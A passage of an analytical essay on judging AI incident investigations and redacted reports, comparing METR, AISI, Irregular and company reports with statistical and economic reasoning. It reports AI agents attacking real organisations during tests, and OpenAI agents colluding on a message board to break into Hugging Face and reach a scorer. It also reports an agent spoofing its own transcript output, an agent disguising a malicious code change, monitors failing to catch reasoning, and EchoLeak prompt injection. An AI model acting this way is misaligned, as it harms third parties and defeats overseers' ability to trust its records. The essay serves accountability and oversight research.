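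Anthropic's agreement with the result is some reassurance. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Anthropic has seen all the evidence, and it has a reason to object because the finding brings it closer to its own threshold and to regulation. On the other hand, rapid progress attracts investors, and the company was preparing to sell them shares.

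The committee had asked on 27 November for the full report or an explanation of each redaction. White refused to supply the report or the omitted information, cited commercial sensitivity for all the redactions together, and called the loss of verifiability a "trade-off" that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for withholding the material from the public but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

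Anthropic would not publish the evidence for fear of helping competitors, but it had already shown that evidence to METR without treating this as helping them. To refuse Byrne's request on the same ground, it would have to argue that the committee's Members of Parliament and their staff are less able than METR to keep the evidence secret. That may be true, since METR has detailed procedures for handling such material and a parliamentary committee does most of its work in public.

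## What a published report should disclose about the investigation

METR was at least able to tell readers roughly where evidence was missing from its assessment of Anthropic. Incident investigators need to do the same and also explain how they worked, because readers who cannot see the evidence have little else to judge by. When METR published its four-company pilot in May 2026, it called for future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

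### METR's proposal of July 2026

METR's proposal, published on 28 July 2026, mainly concerns what companies should disclose to investigators. According to The Decoder's summary, AI companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in more depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it in depth. The investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would also look for causes in training, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly, and assess whether the company's planned fix would address the cause.

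METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also get complete transcripts, interview staff and run AI classifiers over the training data, for instance to count similar incidents during training. The most thorough investigations would include experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how they influenced the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and accepts that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner.

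The Hugging Face investigation was the narrower kind. Wijk and colleagues listed the questions from METR's proposal that they did not cover, so readers can compare the result with the proposal. Investigators could also list what access they asked for and whether they got it. Without such a list, readers can easily mistake a quick first inquiry for a complete one.

### Scope, and what counts as one incident

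A report should give the investigation's questions, dates and exclusions, so that readers do not assume investigators found no problems in areas they did not examine. It should also say who chose each limit, because a start date that investigators picked after seeing the evidence deserves more trust than one the company picked for them.

Publishing the terms before anyone knows the results is better still, because readers can then tell if the investigators got less time or access than was announced. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that METR would investigate four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators. An extension needs both sides' consent,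 although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

A report should also define "incident". All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. In Irregular's tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta attacked real organisations in what were supposed to be simulations. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, Irregular described all its customers' disclosures as concerning "the same underlying issue" and "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic counted seven runs as four incidents because Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked the same company in four of the runs. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to Irregular's approach in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, arguing that a shared root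 cause does not turn several incidents into one.

An engineer repairing the test needs to know the number of causes, while someone who wants to know how often a model attacks needs the number of runs. A report that gives only the smallest count can make the problem look smaller than it was.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was clearer about its counts after agents in one of its own tests targeted real people in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs and states that the 19 were not separate incidents. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. The report also gives the number of runs for each model, so readers can work out that Mythos 5 broke the rules in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (about 3%).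 It gives readers enough detail to see that the 21% is not a clean estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Irregular, by contrast, reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 "advanced simulations" but does not disclose how many simulations there were.

### How the investigators found their evidence

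A count of incidents also depends on where investigators looked. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents, which it had found by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in that set. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other case as severe. Readers who know how the search worked can see that this result comes from a very wide search by an AI and does not prove that no other such case exists.

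Reports should also disclose which records the company no longer had. The fourth incident happened in January, seven months before anyone found it. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after 30 days, its default for customers' data in 2025, nobody could have found it.

Whether the investigators could run the model affects how far readers should trust their account of its motives. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It based this explanation on the models' chains of thought. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. By then, its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and stopped only when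 the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing.

Wijk and colleagues could not do this experiment because they could not run OpenAI's research model. They had far more agents to compare than Anthropic did, and they could compare the agents' private writing with their message board posts. But their explanation of why the agents attacked relies on the same kind of evidence as the explanation Anthropic had to revise.

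If AI systems read most of the transcripts, a report should name the model and describe the mistakes that the investigators caught. Wijk and colleagues do both. One of their AI agents missed a large amount of data when making an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the AI reviewing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since the other agents on the board had approved it.

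Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tested new monitoring software that reads chains of thought. The software would not have caught Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the software to conclude that no real systems were at risk. Readers who know that an AI did the first reading can allow for the chance that it was too easily convinced.

### People, payment and shared drafts

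Names and employers help readers judge whether the investigators had the right expertise and any reason to be lenient. The METR–Redwood report gives both for its three authors. Without them, readers might have mistaken it for a security audit, which would have needed specialists in computer intrusions. Personal ties matter too, and general policies do not cover them all. For example, METR's policy of refusing donations from AI companies' employees does not address friendships or job offers. METR's disclosure in November that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic is a better model because it concerns someone who worked on that assessment.

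Payment in kind is easy to overlook. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A figure for one investigation, such as the $400,000 of credits in the Hugging Face case, therefore covers only part of the relationship. A report should also disclose any continuing supply of access or tokens, because a company could end it after an unwelcome report.

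The same METR page labels each evaluation either a partnership or work with no company involvement. Twelve of the 15 evaluations listed are partnerships, and the other three all concern Chinese models. The label is useful, but the terms of partnerships vary widely, as two evaluations of OpenAI models show. In November 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. By June 2026, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not approve conclusions about safety (METR, 2026).

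A report should state who could remove text, on what grounds, and who settled disagreements. If readers learn only that a company "reviewed" a draft, some will assume that it approved the findings and others that it only looked for secrets. Involvement by a communications team is especially worth disclosing, since part of its job is to protect the company's reputation. METR reported that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the June review. That is reassuring, but with only an informal understanding, METR would have had little to rely on if OpenAI had pressed for more.

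Readers also need to know whether the text marks every redaction. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR judged that, on balance, Anthropic's public reasons justified the redactions, and found that the public version marked them accurately. Such a check is valuable because it comes from outside the company that made the redactions.

Finally, readers should know who saw whose drafts, because two accounts that agree may come from the same source. OpenAI and Irregular both explain that a misconfigured test gave models access to the internet, and that the name of a fictional target matched a real domain. Their agreement adds little to what Irregular found, because Irregular had notified OpenAI of the incident on 29 July and writes that most of its own findings coincide with what it had already shared through joint work on others' disclosures.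 Irregular also held back its post until the relevant customers had commented publicly.

### The redaction summary statement

METR has tried several ways of telling readers what is missing from a report. After it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions in a comment on LessWrong. They were details and wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato added that none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone. With this list, readers could partly judge that for themselves. Anyone interested in how GPT-5 reasoned could see that longer extracts had been redacted and treat the published ones with more caution.

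The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 opens with a standard sentence that METR calls a redaction summary statement. It states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, nothing important to METR's conclusions is missing at the request of any of the four companies. METR calls a statement "qualified" if it has to include an exception. The METR–Redwood report uses almost the same sentence for OpenAI. The summary at the top of METR's November assessment of Anthropic is clearly qualified, since it discloses that a majority of the most informative evidence is missing.

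A statement that nothing important is missing from a report is informative only if the investigators could have published a qualified statement instead. METR had the right to publish a qualified statement in November, and did. The July agreement with OpenAI did not guarantee that right, so OpenAI could perhaps have removed an admission that something important was missing. Wijk and colleagues probably did not expect this, because they describe the statement as their own view of whether anything important was missing.

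The August statement begins with an exception for redactions "explicitly noted in this report". The investigators and OpenAI tried to agree on a description of each redaction, and the statement covers only important redactions that they could not agree how to describe. OpenAI could therefore have removed a great deal of important evidence without making the statement false, as long as a note marked each gap. Readers have to collect these notes from brackets and footnotes. In the notes, the investigators call the missing details about container resets unimportant, but give no opinion on the missing context about how OpenAI trained its research model.

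The next words, "OpenAI redacted", do not cover information missing for any other reason, such as evidence that agents destroyed or that OpenAI never supplied. They also do not cover edits to tone and emphasis.

"Important" is a matter of degree, and only the investigators know how significant a detail had to be to count. In May, METR described the equivalent decision as a subjective judgement call. Ten missing details might each be unimportant but collectively change a reader's impression of how well the agents worked together. Readers cannot tell from the statement whether the investigators considered the redactions one by one or as a whole.

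The last words, "to our conclusions", narrow the statement most. The investigators' conclusions answer seven questions, none of which concerns OpenAI's safeguards. If OpenAI had removed a sentence about a monitoring system that failed to detect the message board, the removal would have mattered a great deal to a regulator but would not have affected any conclusion in the report. The investigators could have left the gap unmarked, and the statement would still have been true. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the statement does not rule it out.

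Investigators could fix much of this by combining the 2025 list with the 2026 judgement. They would list the kinds of material removed, say which kinds mattered and to which questions, and say whether any concerned subjects outside the scope. They could also report how many redactions they had unsuccessfully opposed. They could disclose all of this without revealing any secrets.

### The evidence needed to explain an agent's behaviour

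Because the redaction statement depends on the investigators' own conclusions, readers also need an independent list of what it takes to explain an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, provide one, drawing on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields. They divide the causes of an incident into three types:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, the training method, its standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools.
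- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a tool with excessive permissions or a web page containing hostile instructions.
- Cognitive errors are failures in handling the situation. An agent may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a sound plan badly.

Ezell and colleagues then match evidence to causes. Records of an agent's reasoning and actions can help identify all three types of cause. Documentation of the system and its recent changes helps identify system factors, and information about the tools helps identify contextual ones. If investigators can also run the same version of the model under the same conditions, they can try to reconstruct the incident.

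One example from Ezell and colleagues is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers steal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories explained what happened but not why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have treated them as a genuine request, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. A fix for one of these faults might not help with the other. The researchers conclude that investigators would need the detailed logs and reasoning traces to diagnose the problem properly, though they accept that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision.

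They recommend that an incident report name the exact version of the model, its non-sensitive settings and the tools it used, and include activity logs with sensitive parts removed. Developers should keep the complete logs, training information and records of changes for investigators who ask. This division is sensible because it lets a company protect its secrets while still telling the public what kind of evidence exists.

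By this standard, Wijk and colleagues had excellent evidence about contextual factors, such as impossible tasks and a shared message board, but hardly any about system factors. A reader would not learn this from the redaction statement, because the investigators never had most of the missing evidence, so OpenAI could not have redacted it.

### Four incident reports compared

Irregular and AISI each investigated their own tests, but a reader can check much more of AISI's report than of Irregular's post. The Record quoted Woodward as saying that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". He pointed out that it gives no dates, names nobody responsible for the repairs and sets no criteria for judging whether they worked. He also noticed that the post offers three explanations for the clash between the fictional company name and a real domain. Irregular blames human oversight,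 then says the domain was too little known for its check to find, and later warns that new domains can appear after a test is designed. Its plan to keep rechecking names would directly address only the last explanation.

Part of the criticism was inaccurate. The Record wrote that Irregular had not said whether the affected third parties knew about the attacks, but the current version of the post says twice that they had been told. Irregular may also owe its customers confidentiality, which would limit what it could publish about their models.

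A more serious weakness is that readers could not test one of Irregular's conclusions, because it published none of the models' reasoning. Irregular wrote that the main incident revealed nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the target was so poorly protected. This may be right about hacking ability, but Anthropic's later assessment found that Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company, assumed that it was a permitted target and hardly questioned this, which Anthropic called reckless.

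AISI disclosed more, including its own mistakes. It had deliberately left internet access open, had not reconsidered that risk quickly enough as models improved, and had misconfigured some tasks so that they appeared to agents to have no legitimate solution. It also published a 35-page technical report, which according to Out-Law sets out five possible contributing factors. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning published by AISI that shows an agent concluding that the GitHub site it is using is probably real. Publishing this reasoning lets readers question AISI's interpretation as well as its facts.

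| What readers need to know | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI's own report | Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigated | Three named outsiders | OpenAI, with outside advisers | Irregular; no names | AISI; METR review planned |
| Scope | Seven questions, dates and a list of exclusions | May 2026 to the repair plan, as OpenAI chose | Mainly one test scenario | 122 runs on two simulated networks |
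| How they selected evidence | Keyword search, with a test for missing activity | Partly unclear; one chart covers "some part of training" | "All relevant logs", with no further detail | All 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading |
| Control over the text | OpenAI could remove anything non-public | OpenAI's own choice | Irregular's own choice; no statement of omissions | No company role mentioned in the summary |
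| Money and interests | No fee; about $400,000 in credits | A company examining its own conduct | A supplier examining a service it sells to AI companies | A public body examining its own test |
| Contact before publication | OpenAI saw six drafts; the authors did not see OpenAI's report | Drew on the outsiders' findings | Joint work on others' disclosures | GitHub notified; no mention of whether AI companies saw drafts |

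The gap in AISI's column matters because AISI relies on Anthropic and OpenAI for models with some safeguards switched off. AISI could close the gap with one sentence saying whether either company had reviewed the text. AISI and METR were still working out the scope of the outside review when the report came out, so they also had a chance to publish the review's terms before it began.

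## What a redacted conclusion can support

Redaction weakens some claims in a report more than others. A single transcript can prove that an agent once did something, but showing that no agent ever did it requires nearly all the transcripts. A reader can therefore accept some conclusions from a heavily redacted report, but has reason to doubt others even when little is redacted.

### Six kinds of claim

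| Claim | What it needs | How well it survives redaction |
|---|---|---|
| It happened at least once | One authentic record and enough context to understand it | Very well |
| It happened this often | A complete or random set of records, and a reliable count | Well, if the company leaves in the count, the total and the method |
| It did not happen | Nearly all the records, and a search that would have found it | Well, if readers can see how complete the records were |
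| This is why it happened | Details of training, and cases where it did not happen | Poorly |
| It was this serious | Records of the harm, including the victims' own | Well as a minimum, poorly as a maximum |
| The fix works | Tests or records from after the fix | Poorly, and often the evidence does not exist yet |

Wijk and colleagues describe a transcript in which an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL". The recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", because the agent had set up a hidden program that replaced the command. This one record is enough to show that agents could falsify their own transcripts, at least in a small test. OpenAI could have removed every other example without weakening that claim. Readers only have to trust that the record is genuine and that the missing context would not change its meaning.

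Claims about frequency need a count and the total it came from. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, the investigators found nine agents that had received work originating with the coordinator PHASEONE[big]. A reader who cannot see the transcripts can still calculate from this that the true share was probably between 15% and 49%. Nine examples picked by hand would not support any percentage.

An exact count can mislead when the total is missing. Of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI supplied for the last visit, 1,074 came from its research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. This roughly ninefold difference could mean that the research model was more likely to use the message board, or that OpenAI ran more copies of it. The public report puts the number of agents launched at tens of thousands, across several models, but does not break that number down by model, so readers cannot calculate a rate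 for either one.

To show that something did not happen, investigators need nearly complete records and a search that would have caught it. Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier to search all their transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human about the attack. It flagged ten passages, of which three to six showed an agent considering a warning, and none of those agents went on to warn anyone. How much this proves depends on what the search could have missed. Suppose the transcripts contain 90% of what the agents did, which is close to the investigators' own estimate, and the classifier recognises 70% of real warnings, which is an invented figure. The search would then have a 63% chance of finding a single warning and about a 95% chance of finding at least one of three separate warnings.

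The finding is therefore strong evidence that agents did not commonly warn people, but much weaker evidence that no agent ever did. The investigators make a similar distinction for deception aimed at humans, saying their searches could have missed a few serious cases. Their classifier search for falsified transcripts, for example, missed the falsification by PHASEONE10841, the agent that had founded the message board.

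Causes are harder to establish, partly because "why" can mean several things. The investigators had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it, 89 cited solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The AI judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, but the numbers reasonably support a claim about what the agents wrote.

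The redacted conclusions give much less support to a claim about what made the agents behave this way. One agent justified continuing by saying that its task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. A different model might have given up in the same situation. This one probably continued because of its training, which was out of scope and partly redacted. The transcripts were also chosen from agents that had used the message board, so the investigators could not compare those agents with the many thousands that had not used it. To test whether impossible tasks caused the cheating, they would need to know how often agents with solvable tasks looked for a way to cheat. The evidence supports impossible tasks as a likely trigger, but the deeper cause is unknown.

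Severity is easier to establish as a minimum than as a maximum. The investigators' report can show that the incident was at least as serious as it describes, but it cannot rule out something worse. Hugging Face's own logs support the finding that the agents ran code on its servers and took private data, so no redaction by OpenAI can undo that finding. Showing that the agents did nothing worse would require ruling out other harm, and the search for it was limited. The investigators looked for other organisations that agents had hacked on the way to Hugging Face and found no major ones apart from OpenAI, but they read the results quickly. Attacks unrelated to Hugging Face were out of scope.

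Investigators can usually learn whether a fix works only by watching what happens next. Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and moved to a fresh copy of the service on 6 July. The first new runs in the investigators' data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day, agents were again leaving one another messages through Artifactory. This required only the basic permissions they needed to install software. By 13 July they had administrator credentials again.

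On 7 July OpenAI could truthfully have announced that it had found and dealt with the flaw, and readers could not have known that agents could still use the service to communicate. OpenAI's later repair plan was out of scope for Wijk and colleagues, so their report would support no conclusion about it even if OpenAI had redacted nothing.

### Checking a number without seeing the data

Claims about how often something happened, or that it never happened, depend on how complete the records are, and investigators can demonstrate completeness without publishing the records. Wijk and colleagues could compare a copy of the message board with transcripts of the agents that had used it. If a transcript was missing, the agent's messages should still be on the board, but no transcript would show the agent writing them.

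The investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding fragments of files. An AI searched every transcript for each message's writer. It found the exact action that had posted 93 of the messages. For six more, it identified the agent but not the action, in some cases because a reset had erased that part of the transcript or the transcript ended too early. It found no writer for the remaining message.

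From these numbers alone, a reader can work out how much could be missing. Suppose the agents in the dataset had written a share *p* of all the messages. The chance of failing to trace at most one message in 100 would then be:

*p*¹⁰⁰ + 100 × *p*⁹⁹ × (1 − *p*)

If the true share *p* were 90%, a result this good would come up about once in 3,000 attempts. For any *p* below about 95.3%, the chance is less than 5%, so 95.3% is the one-sided 95% lower bound. The investigators say the share was "well over 95%". That fits their best estimate of 99%, but the sample alone supports a lower bound only a little over 95%.

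Using the 93 exact matches instead gives a lower bound of about 87% for the share of activity that the transcripts record. The best estimate is 93%, and the investigators cautiously put the figure at slightly over 90%. Their breakdown of the partial matches lists seven messages rather than the six mentioned in the text, so the categories add up to 101. The error hardly matters, but readers can notice it only because the investigators published the breakdown.

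The same method had exposed the gaps in the earlier dataset of about 285 transcripts:

| Transcripts | Messages tested | Traced to a writer | Range for the true share (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285, first search | 15 about the attack | 3 | 4 to 48% |
| About 285, closer search by OpenAI | The same 15 | 6 | 16 to 68% |
| About 285, larger sample by OpenAI | About 300 about the attack | 25% | 20 to 30% |
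| About 1,300 | 100 of any kind | 99 | At least 95.3% |

A count of three messages out of 15 supported the investigators' warning that they held only a minority of the activity related to the attack, but a count of six did not, because the true share could then have been as high as 68%. OpenAI confirmed the warning with a larger sample. It drew 2,000 messages and kept the 300 or so that were clearly about attacking Hugging Face. It put the true share slightly above the 25% it had traced, because its search had probably missed some writers.

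The increase from three to six also shows that the result depends on how thoroughly someone searches. Overlooking a writer is a fairly safe mistake because it makes the dataset seem less complete than it is. The final search may have been more prone to naming the wrong writer, which makes the dataset seem more complete, because the investigators told the AI to try again with creative methods whenever it failed. The 93 exact matches are less likely to be wrong than the six that rest partly on context. Even if all six were mistaken, the agents in the dataset would still account for about 93% of the sample.

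Publishing the design supports the number because readers don't have to rely on the investigators' general impression that the data seemed complete. They still have to trust that the draw was random, that the investigators reported the first sample they drew and not the best of several, that the AI traced the messages correctly, and that the copy of the board was complete. OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts, so it could in principle have removed an agent from both. Nothing suggests that it tried, and doing so cleanly would be difficult because other agents had replied to that agent's messages and their transcripts would still mention it.

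The result applies only to the main message board. Agents also communicated in other places, but OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory. The investigators thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen but did not check it carefully. Multiplying the result by 95% gives a cautious minimum of about 90% for all such messages.

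The sample also measures messages, not agents. The board held about 63,000 messages, excluding files, so a missing 1% would be about 630 messages. Those could have come from a few very busy agents or from several hundred that posted once or twice each. The test therefore doesn't show that the dataset includes 95% of the agents.

None of this required OpenAI to disclose a trade secret, because a sample size, a sampling rule and a count do not reveal how a model works. Investigators could publish these details for almost any number in a report, including numbers based on transcripts that will never become public.

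### How far a redaction should change a reader's mind

Sampling cannot help with a blacked-out passage, because readers don't know what kind of information it contained. Some will assume the company is hiding something, while others will accept the stated reason. An example with invented numbers gives a rough idea of how suspicious readers should be.

Suppose 1,000 incident reports each contain one sensitive passage. In 300 of them the passage reveals something damaging about the company, and in the other 700 it is harmless. Companies redact 90% of the damaging passages and 40% of the harmless ones, for example to protect a real trade secret. That makes 270 damaging redactions and 280 harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees a redaction should therefore raise the probability that it hides something damaging from 0.30 to 270/550, or about 0.49.

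Now suppose the investigators can publish a statement that the company removed nothing important, and assume for simplicity that the damaging passages are the important ones. Careful and independent investigators publish the statement in 95% of the cases where it is true and, through error or too much tact, in 10% of the cases where it is false. Investigators who depend on the company's goodwill also publish it in 95% of the cases where it is true, but they publish it in 50% of the cases where it is false.

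| What the reader knows | Damaging passages | Harmless passages | Chance that the passage is damaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 300 | 700 | 0.30 |
| The company redacted the passage | 270 | 280 | 0.49 |
| Independent investigators also say nothing important is missing | 27 | 266 | 0.09 |
| Dependent investigators say the same | 135 | 266 | 0.34 |

The same sentence lowers the probability to 0.09 when the investigators are independent, but only to 0.34 when they are dependent, which leaves the reader slightly more suspicious than before learning of the redaction. Both groups handle harmless redactions identically, so the difference comes from whether they would have refused to publish the statement if it were false.

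If companies instead redacted harmless passages as often as damaging ones, a redaction would not be evidence of damaging content, and the probability would stay at 0.30. OpenAI's limit of thirty quotations comes close to this case. The investigators chose which quotations to keep, so a missing quotation is hardly a sign that OpenAI disliked it. A company's decision to remove a specific sentence is better evidence of a motive.

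A missing statement can be more revealing than a published one. If independent investigators have the right to publish the statement and don't, only 14 harmless cases and 243 damaging ones remain, and the probability of a damaging case rises from 0.49 to 0.95. The probability stays at 0.49 if they never had that right, because the statement would be missing either way. Readers can know which situation applies only if the investigators disclose the terms of their agreement.

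Wijk and colleagues are hard to place between the two invented groups. They took no fee, and they put their names to a statement that OpenAI's staff would recognize as false if it were false. But concern about future invitations influenced how Wijk and colleagues negotiated redactions. Publishing a false statement is a much bigger step than softening a sentence, so they are probably closer to the independent group. If they would have published a false statement 20% of the time, the probability in the example would be 0.17.

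### Why silence doesn't expose a company

According to an economic argument usually known as unravelling, companies with nothing to hide will publish everything, so readers should need none of these calculations. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version of it in 1981.

Suppose a sensitive passage can rank from 1 (very damaging) to 5 (harmless), and each rank is equally likely. If every company redacts its passage, readers will assume an average of 3. Companies with a 4 or a 5 look worse than they deserve, so they publish. Readers then realise that a redacted passage must rank 3 or lower and assume an average of 2, which gives companies with a 3 a reason to publish. Companies with a 2 follow for the same reason. In the end only companies with a 1 redact, and readers can infer that any redacted passage is very damaging.

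The argument requires that publishing itself does the company no harm, and this is the condition that incident reports most obviously break. Suppose publishing also reveals a trade secret, which hurts the company as much as losing 1.2 points of reputation. A company with a 5 still publishes, because it keeps the equivalent of 3.8 points and silence would leave it with 3. Once those companies have published, readers assume an average of 2.5 for the rest, so a company with a 4 publishes too and keeps 2.8. The average for silent companies then falls to 2. A company with a 3 would keep only 1.8 by publishing, so it stays silent and the process stops. Readers then can't tell whether a redaction hides a middling passage or a very damaging one.

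Readers must also know that the company has something to disclose. They can see a marked redaction, but they may not know that the company has left records out of the investigation. Finally, they must be suspicious of silence, and experiments suggest that many people aren't suspicious enough.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. One player learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The informed player earned more when the guess was high, and the guesser earned more when it was accurate. Revealing the number was free and lying was impossible, so the theory predicted that almost everyone would reveal it.

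In practice, the informed players revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones. Many guessers did not lower their guesses enough when a number was withheld. The informed players' beliefs about how others would guess were accurate on average, and those who expected higher guesses withheld more. Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when players did not get repeated feedback about how accurate their guesses had been.

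Readers of incident reports are in a similar position, since they rarely find out what was behind a redaction. But players in the game had no innocent reason to stay silent, so the guessers should have assumed the worst. AI companies often do have an innocent reason to redact, and a reader who always assumed the worst would often be wrong. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people are probably too trusting by default when information is missing, and that companies may be able to predict this.

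### Evidence from company contracts

The invented example assumed that companies redact damaging passages more often than harmless ones. Studies of publicly traded American companies provide some real evidence on this. According to SMU's *Redacted* (2023), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, requires companies to disclose within four days that they have entered into an important contract. A company could ask the SEC for permission to redact parts of the contract. *Do firms redact information from material contracts to conceal bad news?* (Bao, Kim and Su, 2022) explains that the redacted information had to be immaterial to investors and harmful to the company's competitive position if published.

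*Redacted Disclosure* (Verrecchia and Weber, 2006) found that when companies redacted contracts, share dealers' protection against better-informed traders made up a larger part of the gap between their buying and selling prices. Investors also traded the shares less, and it took less trading to move the price. This suggests that some people had an advantage over ordinary investors, which would be strange if the redacted information had really been immaterial.

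The study also found that companies in competitive industries redacted more often, as one would expect if they were protecting secrets from rivals. Companies that were losing money also redacted more often, which is consistent with a wish to hide bad news. Companies issuing long-term debt redacted less, perhaps because lenders demand more information before committing money for years. By the same logic, an AI company may redact less when it needs something from its readers.

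Bao and colleagues tried to distinguish companies that asked to redact contracts to hide bad news from those that asked in order to protect proprietary information. They used short selling, in which investors bet that a share price will fall, as a sign that some investors already suspected a problem. Companies that asked to redact went on to perform worse when short selling was higher than the usual factors could explain, and better when it was unusually low. The researchers conclude, in a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that both motives were present.

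Both kinds of redaction used the same legal procedure, so readers needed a warning sign from outside the document to tell them apart. No market takes bets on individual AI incidents in this way, but a victim's logs or a similar incident at another company can also provide a warning sign. A redaction deserves more suspicion when outside evidence already points to a problem in the area it covers.

In 2019 the SEC reduced its oversight of redacted contracts under the FAST Act. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, found that companies then redacted more often. Trading by company insiders also became more pronounced, which suggests that at least some of the missing information was valuable. The comparison is not conclusive, because other things may have changed in the same period. The speed at which share prices absorbed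 news also did not show the same effect. The rise in redactions is still relevant to AI incident reports, because companies usually redact those without any outside approval.

The contract studies can detect patterns because they cover many companies and a market that reacts within days. Only a few outside reports on AI incidents exist, and nobody can measure their readers' reactions as precisely. The SEC required redacted information to be immaterial, whereas OpenAI could remove anything non-public. The contract studies may therefore understate how much important information a redacted incident report could leave out.

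### Evidence from drug trials

Drug trials offer a closer comparison, because outside researchers try to judge a company's technical work from documents the company has redacted. A trial's protocol is the plan its investigators write beforehand. Readers who have it can check whether the company changed what it was measuring after seeing the results.

For *Redactions in protocols for drug trials*, Marquardsen, Ogden and Gøtzsche (2018) used Denmark's freedom of information law to request protocols that an ethics committee had approved between October 2012 and March 2013. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *Drug trial protocol redactions by industry sponsors exposed*, they asked for 78 and excluded eight that did not fit the study. Of the 34 remaining commercial protocols, 17 had redactions and nine had none. Companies refused access to another five, and documents were missing for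 three. Of the 36 non-commercial protocols, 34 had no redactions.

Marquardsen and colleagues then checked 22 kinds of information they had chosen in advance. Companies had most heavily redacted the sections where earlier research had found serious problems with published trials. These included the definition of outcomes, the handling of missing data, the detection of harmful side effects, and the company's access to results during the trial. Redactions also differed widely between protocols from the same company, which is hard to explain if the company was applying a consistent rule about trade secrets. The researchers could find no legitimate rationale for the redactions.

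This is worrying evidence, but it does not prove that the companies were hiding misconduct. The researchers could not read the missing text, and a detailed statistical plan might be valuable to a rival as well as to a critic. Seventeen protocols is also a small sample. The redactions kept information from outside researchers, but the ethics committees that approved the trials had seen the full protocols, as the researchers pointed out in a reply published by The BMJ. Like those committees, Wijk and colleagues had access to information that readers of their report do not have.

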